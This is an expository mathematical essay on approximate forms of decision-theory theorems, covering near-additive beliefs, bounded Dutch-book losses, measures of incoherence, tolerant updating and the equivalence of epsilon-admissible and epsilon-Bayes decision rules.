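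We then cut these events into pieces and join the pieces into fewer events, using a sparse network called an expander graph. The graph has one point on the left for each event in the list and two thirds as many points on the right, with six lines from each left point. The lines let us pair the points in any group of up to half the left side with different points on the right. Each state belongs to half the events, so we can pair those events with points on the right and send the state along the lines used in the pairing. The states sent along a line form a piece of the event at its left end. Each state reaches a given right point at most once, so the pieces that arrive there don't overlap, and we join them into a new event.

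Suppose the list has N events. The old events total nearly NM, and the new ones total at most 2NM/3, since there are two thirds as many. If g were exactly additive, cutting and joining would not change the total, so M would be about zero. Because g is only nearly additive, each cut or join can change the total by up to Δ, and there are about ten cuts and joins per old event. A third of M is therefore at most about 10Δ, and M is at most a little over 30Δ. The original proof gave a constant of 44.5 because it counted the errors less tightly.

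This calculation depends only on the graph, not on the number of states. Bondarenko and colleagues got their improvement by using a graph with an average of 5.05 lines per point instead of six. The 2026 proof combines two schemes for cutting and joining.

### From a measure to a probability

The measure μ may not be a probability, because it can assign negative numbers to some events. But f is never negative, so μ is never below −KΔ. The states with negative weights therefore have a total weight of at least −KΔ, and setting those weights to zero raises μ by at most KΔ on any event. The weights now sum to between 1 − KΔ and 1 + 2KΔ. Dividing by this sum gives a probability P and changes the value of any event by at most 2KΔ. Adding these two changes to the original error of KΔ shows that P differs from f by at most 4KΔ, or about 75Δ, on any event.

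We can roughly halve this bound by considering complements. If the weights summed to more than 1 before the division, dividing lowered them, so P exceeds f by at most 2KΔ on any event, including the complement of A. Since f(A) and f(not A) sum to 1 to within Δ, P(A) can fall short of f(A) by at most 2KΔ + Δ. If the weights summed to less than 1, the same reasoning gives a smaller error. The bound is therefore (2K + 1)Δ, or about 38.4Δ.

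With few states, it is better to add up the matching probabilities of the individual states and rescale them to sum to 1. For n states, the same argument gives a bound of (n − 1)Δ, which is the smaller of the two bounds for up to 39 states. The table shows the largest possible difference between f and P.

| Δ | 3 states | 11 states | Any number of states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.038 |
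| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | no guarantee (1.92) |

With a Δ of 0.001, P predicts which of two bets on the same prize the agent prefers whenever their probabilities differ by more than 0.077. With a Δ of 0.05 and many states, the bound exceeds 1, so any probability would satisfy it.

Showing experimentally that Δ is as low as 0.001 would be hard. The questions in the Dutch survey locate each matching probability only to within an interval at least 0.01 wide. The discrepancy in additivity involves three matching probabilities, so it is known only to within an interval at least 0.03 wide. Even a perfectly additive respondent's answers could not show that Δ is below 0.015.

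The constant is much smaller for agents whose errors follow a simple pattern. One example is a cautious agent, for whom f(A) + f(B) ≤ f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B) for all events, where A ∩ B is the event that both happen. If we list the states in any order and give each one the amount by which f rises when we add it to the states before it, these amounts form a probability P. The inequality ensures that P(A) is at least f(A) for every event. Applying this to the complement gives P(A) ≤ 1 − f(not A) ≤ f(A) + Δ. So P is within Δ of f for any number of states, which is a useful guarantee even when Δ is as large as 0.05. Feige and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the opposite inequality.

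An observer also has to find the nearby measure, which gets harder as the number of states grows. Asking about single states can produce large errors, as with the fifty horses. Feige and colleagues instead ask about carefully chosen larger events, and the number of questions they need is proportional to the number of states, n. If f is within δ of an additive measure, their method finds one whose error on an event with m states is at most a constant times δ(1 + √m). They also cite a proof that any method will sometimes have an error of at least about δ√n/log n, unless the number of questions grows faster than every power of n.

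### Acts that pay different amounts of money

A bet on an event has only one prize. Chambers and Echenique consider acts that pay some non-negative amount of money in each of d states, for an agent who is risk neutral when the chances are known. They define u(x) as the sure amount that the agent finds as good as the act x. If independence held exactly, averaging two acts state by state would average their values. They allow a discrepancy of up to ε:

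|u((x + y)/2) − (u(x) + u(y))/2| ≤ ε.

If preferences are also continuous and the agent likes money in every state, there are probabilities p₁, …, p_d such that the expected payment p₁x₁ + … + p_d x_d differs from u(x) by at most 2ε for every act x.

The proof repeatedly doubles the stakes. The average of 2x and an act that pays nothing is x, so u(x) is within ε of u(2x)/2. Similarly, u(2x)/2 is within ε/2 of u(4x)/4, and so on. These differences sum to at most 2ε, so u(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ approaches a limit v(x) that is within 2ε of u(x). Dividing by 2ⁿ shrinks any violation of independence towards zero, so v satisfies independence exactly. Its weights are nonnegative because more money is never worse, and they sum to 1 because a sure amount is worth itself, so they are probabilities.

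The constant is only 2 because the axiom is strict at high stakes, where ε is still the same sum of money. If ε is $1, the theorem puts the matching probability within 0.10 of the event's probability under v for a bet with a $20 prize, and within 0.0002 for a $10,000 prize. If payments have an upper limit, the doubling has to stop. The possible acts then form a cube, and a theorem by Bondarenko and colleagues about functions on cubes implies that u is within 146ε of a linear function plus a constant, again for any number of states.

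Preferences are homothetic if multiplying all payments by the same positive number never changes the ranking of two acts. Chambers and Echenique show that u then exactly equals the expected payment, however large ε is. If a homothetic agent violated independence by $1 at some stakes, the violation would grow to $1,000 at stakes a thousand times higher. Violations can therefore stay below a fixed limit at all stakes only if they are zero.

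This explains why the theorem does not apply to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility model, in which the agent has a set of priors and values an act at its lowest expected payment under any of them. Suppose a traveller thinks the probability that a flight runs is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet that pays $100 if it runs is worth $40, and so is a bet that pays $100 if it does not. Their average is a sure $50, so the traveller violates independence by $10. At stakes of $1,000 the violation is $100, so no fixed ε is large enough for all stakes.

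Nevertheless, some maxmin agents are close to having a single prior. If an agent's probabilities for the flight running range from 0.49 to 0.51, we can use a probability of one half to predict the value of every bet to within 1% of the stake. The Kalton and Roberts theorem applies here because matching probabilities do not change with the stakes. The flight running and the flight not running each have a matching probability of 0.49, so Δ is 0.02.

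The smooth ambiguity model, by Peter Klibanoff and colleagues, sometimes satisfies the conditions of the theorem about acts. The agent assigns a weight to each possible prior, calculates the expected payment z under each, and takes the weighted average of a function h(z). Chambers and Echenique study h(z) = √(1 + z²), for an agent who likes not knowing which prior is right, and h(z) = z − e^(−z), for one who dislikes it. Both functions become nearly straight as z grows, and the average of h(z) stays within 1 of the expected payment under the average prior, however large the stakes.

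Suppose the traveller gives equal weight to priors of 0.4 and 0.6 and dislikes not knowing which is right. With h(z) = z − e^(−z), a bet that pays 10 if the flight runs is worth about 4.996, and one that pays 1,000 is worth almost exactly 500. A maxmin agent with the same two priors would value the bets at 4 and 400. Chambers and Echenique argue that behaviour at high stakes determines whether such an approximation exists. They do not suggest that people really stop caring about ambiguity when the stakes are high.

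One of their results about acts, on uncertainty aversion, has a bound that grows with the number of states, d. Uncertainty aversion requires that if two acts are each at least as good as a sure amount c, so is any mixture of them. If mixtures can fall short by up to ε, u is within dε of a function that satisfies the condition exactly. The proof mixes up to d acts one at a time. Mixing them in pairs, then mixing the results in pairs, and so on, reduces the factor from d to log₂ d, rounded up.

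### What is missing for Savage's full theorem

Matching probabilities cover only bets on a single prize and require a wheel or some other device with known chances, which Savage does not assume. The results about acts allow many different payments but take the utility of money as given. Savage derives probabilities and utilities together from preferences between acts with any kind of outcome.

A full approximate version would have to relax the sure-thing principle, under which changing the outcomes that two acts share never changes which act the agent prefers. As Pawitan and Lee point out, the principle involves four acts, two before the change and two after. To relax it, we would have to limit how much the preference can change, but Savage's framework does not start with a unit for measuring this. A search of arXiv found no approximate version of the principle with a bound on the resulting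 error.

For bets on a single prize, we can state an approximate sure-thing principle in terms of matching probabilities f. Suppose event C excludes both A and B. Adding C to both bets should barely change the difference between them, so we require f(A ∪ C) − f(B ∪ C) to be within η of f(A) − f(B). Taking B to be impossible shows that f is then additive up to η. Conversely, if f is additive up to Δ, adding C changes the difference by at most 2Δ. So for these bets, the approximate principle is equivalent to near-additivity, up to a factor of 2. If Δ is 0.01 and an agent's matching probabilities are 0.33 for horse A and 0.30 for horse B, the difference of 0.03 can shrink by at most 0.02, so the agent must still prefer the bet on A when both bets also pay if horse C wins.

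This does not cover acts with three or more outcomes, such as a trip to Cardiff in one state, to Bangkok in another and to Amsterdam in a third. Even if the agent's matching probabilities are close to a probability P and the agent nearly satisfies independence for lotteries, the agent might value this act much less than a lottery with the same probabilities, because the act's chances are unknown. A full theorem would need a condition that limits this difference, and the resulting errors might build up as the number of outcomes grows.

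### Why the constant for beliefs does not grow

For utilities, the factor grows with the logarithm of the number of outcomes, because the suspense-loving agent gains another ε each time its lottery doubles in size. The same construction fails for beliefs. Suppose we add a bonus of ε log₂ k to the matching probability of every event with k states. Two mutually exclusive events with 512 states each get 9ε, or 18ε together, but their union gets only 10ε, so additivity fails by 8ε. The error cannot rise by the same small amount with every doubling, because joining two events adds their errors, whereas mixing two lotteries averages them.

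Another reason is geometric. An event either includes or excludes each state, so we can represent events as the corners of a cube. On the cube, the constant need not grow with the dimension, whereas it does on the simplex of lotteries.

The bound for beliefs is nevertheless larger in most practical cases. Both Δ and the ε for lotteries are differences in probability, so we can compare the factors directly. The factor for beliefs, which comes from turning f into a probability, is at most 38.4. The factor for utilities stays below 38.4 until there are about 350 billion outcomes. Fifty yes-or-no features describe more outcomes than that, and the factor for utilities is then about 50. The factor for beliefs would be only about 7 if K equaled its lower bound of 3.

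## Bettors who can be made to lose only a little

The fifty-horse agent in the previous section has matching probabilities close to a genuine probability, yet anyone who sold all fifty bets at those prices would be sure to lose money. In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used sure loss as the test of whether someone's degrees of belief are probabilities. If we limit the stakes, the most an opponent can be sure of winning equals the distance from the agent's prices to the nearest probability.

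### Prices that admit no sure loss

*How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) describes de Finetti's argument as a game between a bookie and a gambler. The bookie names a price for each bet and must buy or sell it at that price. The gambler then chooses which bets to trade, whether to buy or sell each one, and the stakes, where a stake is the amount a bet pays if it wins. De Finetti's theorem says that the prices are the expected values of the bets under some probability if and only if no finite set of trades makes the bookie lose in every state. Philosophers call such prices, and the degrees of belief behind them, coherent.

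Suppose the bookie's price is $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and also $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. The gambler sells the bookie both bets for $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather, so the bookie loses $0.20.

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the prices are expected values under some probability, every set of trades has an expected profit of zero under that probability, so no set of trades can lose in every state. Nau's *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* proves the other half with a variant of Farkas's lemma, a result about when a system of linear inequalities has a solution. Linear programming can therefore find the trades that exploit a given list of prices.

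The theorem depends on the bookie buying and selling at the same price. The maxmin traveller in the previous section would pay at most $40 for a $100 bet on the flight running, and at most $40 for a $100 bet against it. If the traveller also sold at those prices, a gambler could buy both bets for $80 and be sure to win $20. But the traveller would ask $60 for each bet, so the gambler can't make that trade. Schervish and colleagues describe a generalisation of the theorem in which the buying price is the lowest expected value under a set of probabilities and the selling price is the highest.

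### How large the loss can be

A gambler who can win $0.20 for sure with $1 stakes can win $200,000 with million-dollar stakes, so a sure loss has a definite size only if we limit the stakes. If each stake is at most $1, the bookie's largest sure loss is the sum of the differences between the bookie's prices and the nearest probabilities. In the rain example, prices of 0.5 and 0.5 would be coherent, and each of the bookie's prices is 0.1 away, so the loss is $0.20. If the stakes must instead total $1, the gambler can put only $0.50 on each bet and wins $0.10, which equals the largest single difference.

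De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, credit the result for stakes of at most $1 to a 2015 paper by De Bona and Finger. Nascimento (2023), in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, relates it to a more general theorem about the distance between two sets of probabilities. The loss cannot exceed the distance because the gambler's profit in the worst state is at most the average profit over the states, whatever probability is used to compute the average. The average profit on each bet is at most the stake times the difference between the bookie's price and the bet's expected value, so with stakes of at most $1, the total is at most the sum of these differences. This holds for every probability, including the nearest one. Nascimento uses a minimax theorem to show that some choice of stakes makes the loss equal to the distance.

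The stability constant is therefore exactly 1, however many bets there are. In the theorems about independence and additivity, errors could build up because the relaxed axiom limited the error in only one mixture or one union at a time. Here, the limit applies to every combination of bets, so it already includes any accumulated error.

The kind of limit we put on the stakes matters more when there are many bets. The fifty-horse agent prices each horse at 0.0102. If the gambler buys a $1 bet on every horse, the agent collects $0.51 and pays out $1, for a loss of $0.49. If the fifty stakes must total $1, the loss is just under one cent. (By the Kalton and Roberts theorem, an agent whose beliefs are additive up to Δ can never lose more than about 38.4Δ for sure when the stakes total $1.)

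A small sure loss means that a nearby probability exists, but may not determine which one. In the rain example, every probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.6 has the same summed distance of 0.2 from the bookie's prices. Only the measure that uses the largest single difference makes 0.5 the single closest probability.

### Rates of loss and profit

Another way to fix the scale is to divide the sure loss by the money that one side or the other puts up, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) do in *Two Measures of Incoherence*. In the rain example, the bookie puts up $0.60 on each bet and the gambler puts up $0.40. The bookie loses $0.20 of the $1.20 contributed, a rate of loss of 1/6. The gambler wins $0.20 on $0.80, a rate of profit of 1/4. Schervish et al. suggest using these rates to study arbitrage in financial markets and to measure how incoherent classical statistical methods are.

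De Bona and Staffel list six such measures. Each limits the bookie's contribution, the gambler's contribution or the whole stake, either per bet or in total. The table gives the largest sure loss in the rain example when the limit is $1.

| Quantity limited to $1 | Limit on each bet | Limit on the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stake | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Bookie's contribution | $0.33 | $0.17 |
| Gambler's contribution | $0.50 | $0.25 |

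These measures can rank two bookies' incoherence differently. Schervish and colleagues consider three mutually exclusive events, one of which must happen. One bookie prices them at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Both sets of prices add up to 1.5 and have a summed distance of 0.5 from the nearest probability. The gambler's best rate of profit is 1/3 against the first bookie and 3/7 against the second. The gambler gets 3/7 by selling only the first two bets, because selling the third as well would bring in another $0.20 but tie up another $0.80.

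De Bona and Staffel prefer to limit the stake on each bet. If the limit applies to the total stake instead, the gambler puts everything into the most profitable combination of bets, so the measure reflects only the worst incoherence. An agent who gives a logical truth a probability of zero then gets the same score however sensible its other beliefs are. For such an agent, measures based on contributions leave the rate of profit undefined, because the gambler buys a certain $1 without putting up any money.

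### Random choices and group decisions

Nascimento applies the same theorem to people who choose differently when offered the same menu again. Suppose we offer someone the same menus many times and record how often they pick each option from each menu. In a random utility model, the person draws a ranking of all the options from a fixed probability distribution and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. We can treat each ranking as a state, and each choice frequency as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the ranking puts that option first on that menu. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter showed that the frequencies fit a random utility model exactly when no set of tickets costs more than the most it could pay.

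In Nascimento's relaxed version, a set of tickets may cost up to ε/2 more than its highest possible payout if the numbers of tickets of different kinds differ by at most one. If they differ by more, the allowance grows in proportion. This condition holds if and only if some random utility model has frequencies that differ from the observed ones by at most ε, summed over all options and menus.

In one example with four options, the person picks each option equally often from menus of two or four. From menus of three, the person picks the lowest-numbered option 40% of the time and each of the others 30%. No random utility model fits these frequencies, because the probability of a ranking that places option 1 above option 2 but below both 3 and 4 would have to be 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.05.

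If we approximate the person by someone who always picks at random, the frequencies differ by 8/15 in total. Nascimento finds a mixture of fourteen rankings that reduces this to 1/10. The mixture matches every frequency except two, both on the four-option menu, where it gives option 1 a frequency of 0.3 and option 4 a frequency of 0.2. No other mixture does better, because raising the impossible probability to zero requires changing the four frequencies in the sum by at least 0.05 in total, and any change in one option's frequency requires an equal and opposite change elsewhere on the same menu. Someone who always picks x from one menu and y from another, although both menus contain both options, differs from every mixture by at least 2.

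A group can also suffer something like a sure loss when a planner passes over an option that everyone likes at least as much as the one chosen. The economist John Harsanyi considered a planner who, like everyone in the group, maximises expected utility. In 1955 he proved that if the planner never ranks y above x when everyone likes x at least as much as y (a Pareto condition), then the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

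Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, lets the planner violate this condition by up to ε, so when everyone likes x at least as much as y, the planner's utility for x may be at most ε lower than for y. The planner's utility function is then within ε/2 of a weighted sum of people's utilities with no negative weights, plus a constant. The converse also holds, and when there are finitely many outcomes, the distance to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation. The bound doesn't depend on the number of people or outcomes.

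For example, suppose one person thinks Amsterdam is better than Cardiff and Bangkok and another thinks it is worse, but both are indifferent between Cardiff and Bangkok. The planner's utilities are 1 for Cardiff, 0.9 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam. The largest violation is 0.1, because the planner prefers Cardiff to Bangkok by that much while both people are indifferent. Any weighted sum of the two people's utilities must value Cardiff and Bangkok equally, so the closest one gives both a utility of 0.95, which is off by 0.05 for each. This error is in units of the planner's utility. The scales of the individuals' utilities don't affect it, because the weights can be adjusted to compensate.

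### Is it better to be less incoherent?

Perfect coherence requires certainty about every logical and mathematical truth, which nobody has. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose rates of incoherence as a guide for people who are unsure about such truths. But it is not obvious that getting closer to coherence does any good if one never reaches it.

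Julia Staffel argues in her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that becoming less incoherent has two benefits. Someone who moves from beliefs of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain to 0.55 in each halves the possible sure loss. Their beliefs also become more accurate whatever the weather. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between each belief and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. The move lowers this score from 0.52 to 0.505, and moving to 0.5 in each lowers it to 0.50. De Finetti gave one argument for coherence based on gambling and another based on a quadratic score. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that both arguments lead to the same notion of coherence.

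The degree of incoherence can also measure how much accuracy someone is giving up. The squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is also the largest improvement in the Brier score that any other beliefs could guarantee. The same equality holds for every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up over statements, if we use the measure of distance that corresponds to the score. A score is strictly proper if anyone with coherent beliefs expects their own beliefs to score better than any others.

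However, less incoherent beliefs need not be more accurate. Beliefs of 0.9 in rain and 0.3 in no rain are incoherent, but if it rains, their Brier score is 0.10, far better than the 0.50 of the coherent (0.5, 0.5). Less incoherence means only that the person gives up a smaller guaranteed improvement. Nobody seems to have a conclusive argument that this is a merit in itself. Intuitively, though, someone who turns down an option that would have paid at least $100 more in every state seems a worse decision maker than someone who turns down a guaranteed extra dollar, even if the first happens to end up richer.

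Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, objects to Staffel's practical argument. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but his degrees of belief are 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent beliefs by squared distance are (0.5, 0.5), and adopting them would remove any possibility of sure loss. But suppose Joshua faces this choice:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
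| --- | --- | --- |
| F | 3 | 4 |
| G | −1 | 6 |

G has the higher expected value for anyone whose belief in heads is below 1/3. If Joshua goes by his belief in heads, he takes G, which is worth 4.6 on average given the true chance. Moving to 0.5 removes the sure loss, but he then takes F, which is worth 3.8, or 0.8 less than G.

Konek also compares the pairs of beliefs (0.2, 0.794) and (0.5, 0.5). Only the first pair allows a sure loss, and the loss is small. Yet in every choice between two bets on the coin, the first pair leads to an expected result at least as good as the second pair does, and sometimes better.

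The example does not count against reducing sure loss as such. With stakes of at most $1 per bet, the sure loss equals the summed distance, and by that measure (0.2, 0.8) is as close to Joshua's beliefs as (0.5, 0.5). He can remove the sure loss by correcting only his belief in tails, which is also what his evidence supports. But Konek is right that the size of a sure loss is a poor measure of how badly someone's beliefs guide their choices, since a conspiracy theorist can be perfectly coherent and so face no sure loss.

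To fix this, Konek measures beliefs by how far the resulting choices fall short of the best available, averaged over the two-option choices that the person might face. Under mild assumptions, this average is a strictly proper score, so for any incoherent beliefs, some coherent ones guide action better by this measure in every state. To keep Staffel's claim that one small step can improve both accuracy and guidance for certain, Konek has to assume that the two scores are sufficiently similar. This assumption can fail. For beliefs of 0.9 in a statement and 0.2 in its negation, no step towards coherence is sure to improve both the logarithmic and the spherical score, two standard alternatives to the Brier score. Konek does not fully defend the assumption.

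### Learning from incoherent beliefs

Babic argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that comparisons of incoherence can depend on luck. Two agents, A and B, have beliefs about θ, a coin's chance of landing tails. Each spreads weight over the values of θ from 0 to 1, and coherence requires the total weight to be 1. A's weights, 1/(1 − θ), have an infinite total, while B's, 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), total π, so B is less incoherent.

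They toss the coin once, and each agent multiplies its weight on every value of θ by the probability of the result given that value. B's total becomes π/2 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A's weights all become 1 after heads, which makes A perfectly coherent, but their total is still infinite after tails. Which agent is less incoherent therefore depends on the toss, though both updated in the same way. B's total moves closer to 1 either way, so updating makes B more incoherent only by comparison with A.

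Babic's argument relies on omitting the last step of Bayes' rule, which is to divide by the total. Without that step, even an agent that starts with a uniform, coherent distribution has weights that total only 1/2 after one toss. Babic omits the step because it would erase the incoherence being compared, and because A's weights after tails have no finite total. Babic disputes only Staffel's argument from accuracy and finds the argument from betting losses compelling.

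De Bona and Staffel respond to the conflict in the opposite way, keeping the aim of approximating coherence and changing the rule for updating. Suppose Jane and Clara both give a probability of 0.4 to a flight running on time, 0.4 to its running late, 0.9 to its running at all and 0.1 to a cancellation. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, so with stakes of at most $1 each woman can be made to lose $0.10 for sure. If they learn that the flight is running, Jane plans to give a probability of 0.5 to its being on time, and Clara plans to give 0.3.

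A gambler who knows these plans can add a bet on punctuality that is void if the airline cancels. Jane's plan leaves her largest sure loss at $0.10, but Clara's raises hers to $0.23. Any plan between 4/9 and 5/9 adds nothing to the loss. De Bona and Staffel call this property tolerant conditionalization. An agent can satisfy it by finding coherent beliefs as close as possible to its own, by summed distance, and planning to update as someone with those beliefs would. For a coherent agent, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The results of Schervish and colleagues on the gambler's rate of profit give the same range for an agent who has priced only the three possibilities of on time, late and cancelled.

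For an incoherent agent, the textbook formula can be worse than a tolerant plan. Suppose the agent raises its probability of cancellation from 0.1 to 0.2 and keeps its other beliefs. The textbook formula divides 0.4 by 0.9 to get 4/9. Planning to adopt this value raises the largest sure loss from $0.10 to about $0.14, and only planning to adopt 0.5 keeps the loss at $0.10.

An agent who carries out a tolerant plan ends up coherent whatever it learns, so the reversal in Babic's example cannot arise. But the rule covers only beliefs about finitely many statements, so it does not apply to A's infinite total. De Bona and Staffel also do not regard tolerant updating as a requirement of rationality. It suits people who do not know the source of their incoherence. Someone who discovers the mistake behind it should correct that mistake, even if doing so exposes them to a larger sure loss than a tolerant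 plan would.

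## Decision rules that are close to undominated

Accepting bets that guarantee a loss is a dominated choice, because refusing them all would do better in every state. Wald's theorem applies to decisions of any sort and links undominated rules to priors. In its approximate version, if there are finitely many states and no alternative beats a rule by more than ε in every state, then under some prior the rule is within ε of the best expected result. The stability constant is therefore 1, as in the theorem about sure loss.

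### Guaranteed improvement and regret

The risk of a decision rule in a state is its expected loss if that state is true. Suppose a traveller reads a forecast of whether a flight will run and then decides whether to leave for the airport. The forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not the flight runs. A wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. Following the forecast has a risk of 0.2 in both states. Always leaving has a risk of 0 if the flight runs and 1 if it doesn't. Doing the opposite of the forecast has a risk of 0.8 in both states.

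One measure of how bad it is to do the opposite of the forecast is the guaranteed improvement, which is the largest amount by which a single alternative lowers the risk in every state. Here it is 0.6, because the traveller could follow the forecast instead. Another measure is the rule's smallest regret under any prior, where regret is the rule's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss of any rule. If both states are equally likely, the best rule is to follow the forecast, and the regret is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is the smallest under any prior. If the flight is certain to run, always leaving has zero expected loss, and the regret is 0.8.

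A rule's guaranteed improvement equals its smallest regret if there are finitely many states and basic rules, and the agent can choose among the rules at random. So a rule is ε-admissible (its guaranteed improvement is at most ε) exactly when it is ε-Bayes (its smallest regret is at most ε).

Half of the proof works as it did for sure loss. If an alternative is better by at least g in every state, it is better by at least g on average under every prior, so the smallest regret is at least as large as the guaranteed improvement.

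The other half follows from a game in which a critic picks an alternative rule and an opponent picks the state. The opponent pays the critic the amount by which the alternative improves on the original rule in that state, or collects the difference if the alternative is worse. Both may choose at random. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has a value v. The critic has a random choice that wins at least v on average in every state, and the opponent has one that limits the critic to at most v on average, whatever rule the critic picks. The critic's random choice is a decision rule, so the guaranteed improvement is at least v. The opponent's random choice is a prior under which no rule is better by more than v, so the smallest regret is at most v. Since the smallest regret can't be below the guaranteed improvement, both equal v.

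Battigalli uses this argument for the exact case, where v is zero, but it works for any v. Game theorists know the exact case from a 1984 paper by David Pearce, which showed that an action is a best reply to some belief about the other players if and only if no mixture of actions is strictly better against everything they might do. Battigalli notes that Wald had already proved a related result. Pacuit and Roy (2025) give a similar proof in the *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*. They caution that in games with several opponents, where the states are combinations of the opponents' moves, the belief that justifies an action may have to treat those moves as correlated.

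Definitions of ε-admissibility differ slightly. Duanmu and Roy reject a rule if some alternative is better by at least ε in every state, even if the guaranteed improvement is exactly ε.

### What a poor choice reveals about beliefs

Suppose an agent chooses among three bets on the weather. The numbers are now payoffs, so higher is better.

| Bet | Rain | Dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
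| C | 4 | 4 |

Tossing a coin to choose between A and B pays 5 on average in either state, 1 more than C, and no other mixture guarantees more. If p is the probability of rain, A is worth 10p, B is worth 10(1 − p) and C is worth 4, so C falls short of the best bet by at least 1, and by exactly 1 only when p is 0.5. The theorem needs randomisation here because neither A nor B alone beats C in both states. Without mixtures, the guaranteed improvement on C would be zero, while the smallest regret would still be 1.

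The coin toss also gives a short proof that choosing C wastes at least 1, and the prior of 0.5 gives a short proof that the guaranteed waste is at most 1. A linear program finds both the coin toss and the prior.

An observer who knows the payoffs can use the agent's choice to narrow down the agent's prior, but the result depends on how far the observer allows the agent to fall short of the best expected payoff.

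| Slack | Possible probabilities of rain after choosing C | After choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 only | 0.45 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.35 to 1 |
| 6 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |

If the slack is 1, choosing C reveals the agent's prior exactly, because only one prior makes C close enough to optimal. An exact maximiser reveals less by choosing A. Each further unit of slack widens the range of possible priors by 0.2, and with a slack of 6 even an agent that is certain about the weather could choose C. The observer usually doesn't know the slack, and the choice of C alone shows only that it is at least 1. An agent with a prior of 0.5 and a slack of 1 could choose C, and so could one that is certain of rain and has a slack of 6.

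An observer can infer more from a choice at higher stakes if the slack is a fixed amount. If A and B pay 100 instead of 10, choosing A with a slack of 2 implies that the probability of rain is at least 0.49, compared with 0.4 at the original stakes. If the slack grows in proportion to the stakes, the bound stays at 0.4.

A test that allows a different prior for each choice can also miss losses that appear only when the choices are considered together. Suppose the agent turns down a sure 6 for bet A, and separately turns down another sure 6 for bet B on the same day's weather. Choosing A is optimal if the probability of rain is at least 0.6, and choosing B is optimal if it is at most 0.4, so each choice is exactly Bayes under some prior. But the two bets together pay 10 whatever the weather, while the two sure amounts would have paid 12. Treated as a single rule, the pair of choices has a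 guaranteed improvement of 2 and a smallest regret of 2.

All these inferences take the payoffs as given. If the numbers in the table are dollars and the agent's utility is the square root of the amount, C has a utility of 2 and a win of $10 has a utility of about 3.16. C is then exactly optimal for any probability of rain from 0.37 to 0.63, and the apparent waste of $1 is ordinary caution. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes never wastes anything. We therefore cannot infer an agent's goals from the theorem, and any argument that AI systems have goals because they avoid dominated choices must establish in some other way what counts as a loss for them.

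### Priors that hide waste

As in Battigalli's table, a dominated choice can be optimal for an agent that gives some state a probability of zero. Suppose there are only two options. The first pays 10 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, and the second pays nothing in either state. For an agent certain of dry weather, the second option has a regret of zero. The guaranteed improvement from switching to the first is also zero, because both options pay nothing in dry weather.

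The obvious remedy is to require a prior that gives every state a positive probability, which rules out dominated choices. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) recall in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* that this requirement doesn't rule out any undominated choices if there are finitely many states and the available rules are mixtures of finitely many basic ones.

With infinitely many basic rules, the remedy can be too strict, even if there are only two states. Suppose an agent can have any payoffs x in rain and y in dry weather with x² + y² ≤ 1. The option (1, 0) is undominated, since every other option has a lower payoff in rain. However, it is optimal only for an agent certain of rain. If dry weather has any positive probability, moving a short way along the circle towards (0, 1) raises the expected payoff. The general theorem, as *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states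 it, therefore allows the prior of an admissible rule to give some states zero probability, and also allows admissible rules that are only limits of Bayes rules.

In 1955 the statistician Charles Stein found a condition that distinguishes (1, 0) from dominated rules. For every state and every positive ε, there must be a prior that gives the state a positive probability q and under which the rule's regret is at most εq. A dominated rule cannot meet this condition. If an alternative is never worse and is better by g in some state, the rule's regret is at least gq under every prior, which is too large for any ε below g. In the example where the agent takes nothing, g is 10. The option (1, 0) meets the condition. If the probability of dry weather is 0.01, its regret is about 0.00005, which is 0.005 times that probability, and this ratio falls towards zero as dry weather becomes less likely.

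The problem returns if we allow slack, even if every state has a positive probability. If the probability of rain is 0.01, taking nothing has a regret of only 0.1, so an agent with a slack of 0.1 may do it. An agent with a slack of 2 may take nothing even if the probability of rain is as high as 0.2. To limit the waste, we have to require that every state has a probability of at least some m > 0. If a rule is ε-Bayes under such a prior, an alternative that is never worse can't be better by more than ε/m in any state. With 100 equally likely states and an ε of 0.1, the alternative can still be better by 10 in one of them.

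The minimax argument also works for priors with this minimum. With n states, the smallest regret equals the largest value, over all alternatives, of

(1 − nm) × (the smallest improvement in any state) + m × (the sum of the improvements).

For the agent that takes nothing, the improvements are 10 and 0, so with a minimum probability of m = 0.05, the smallest regret is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. When m is zero, the smallest regret equals the smallest improvement, as in the original theorem.

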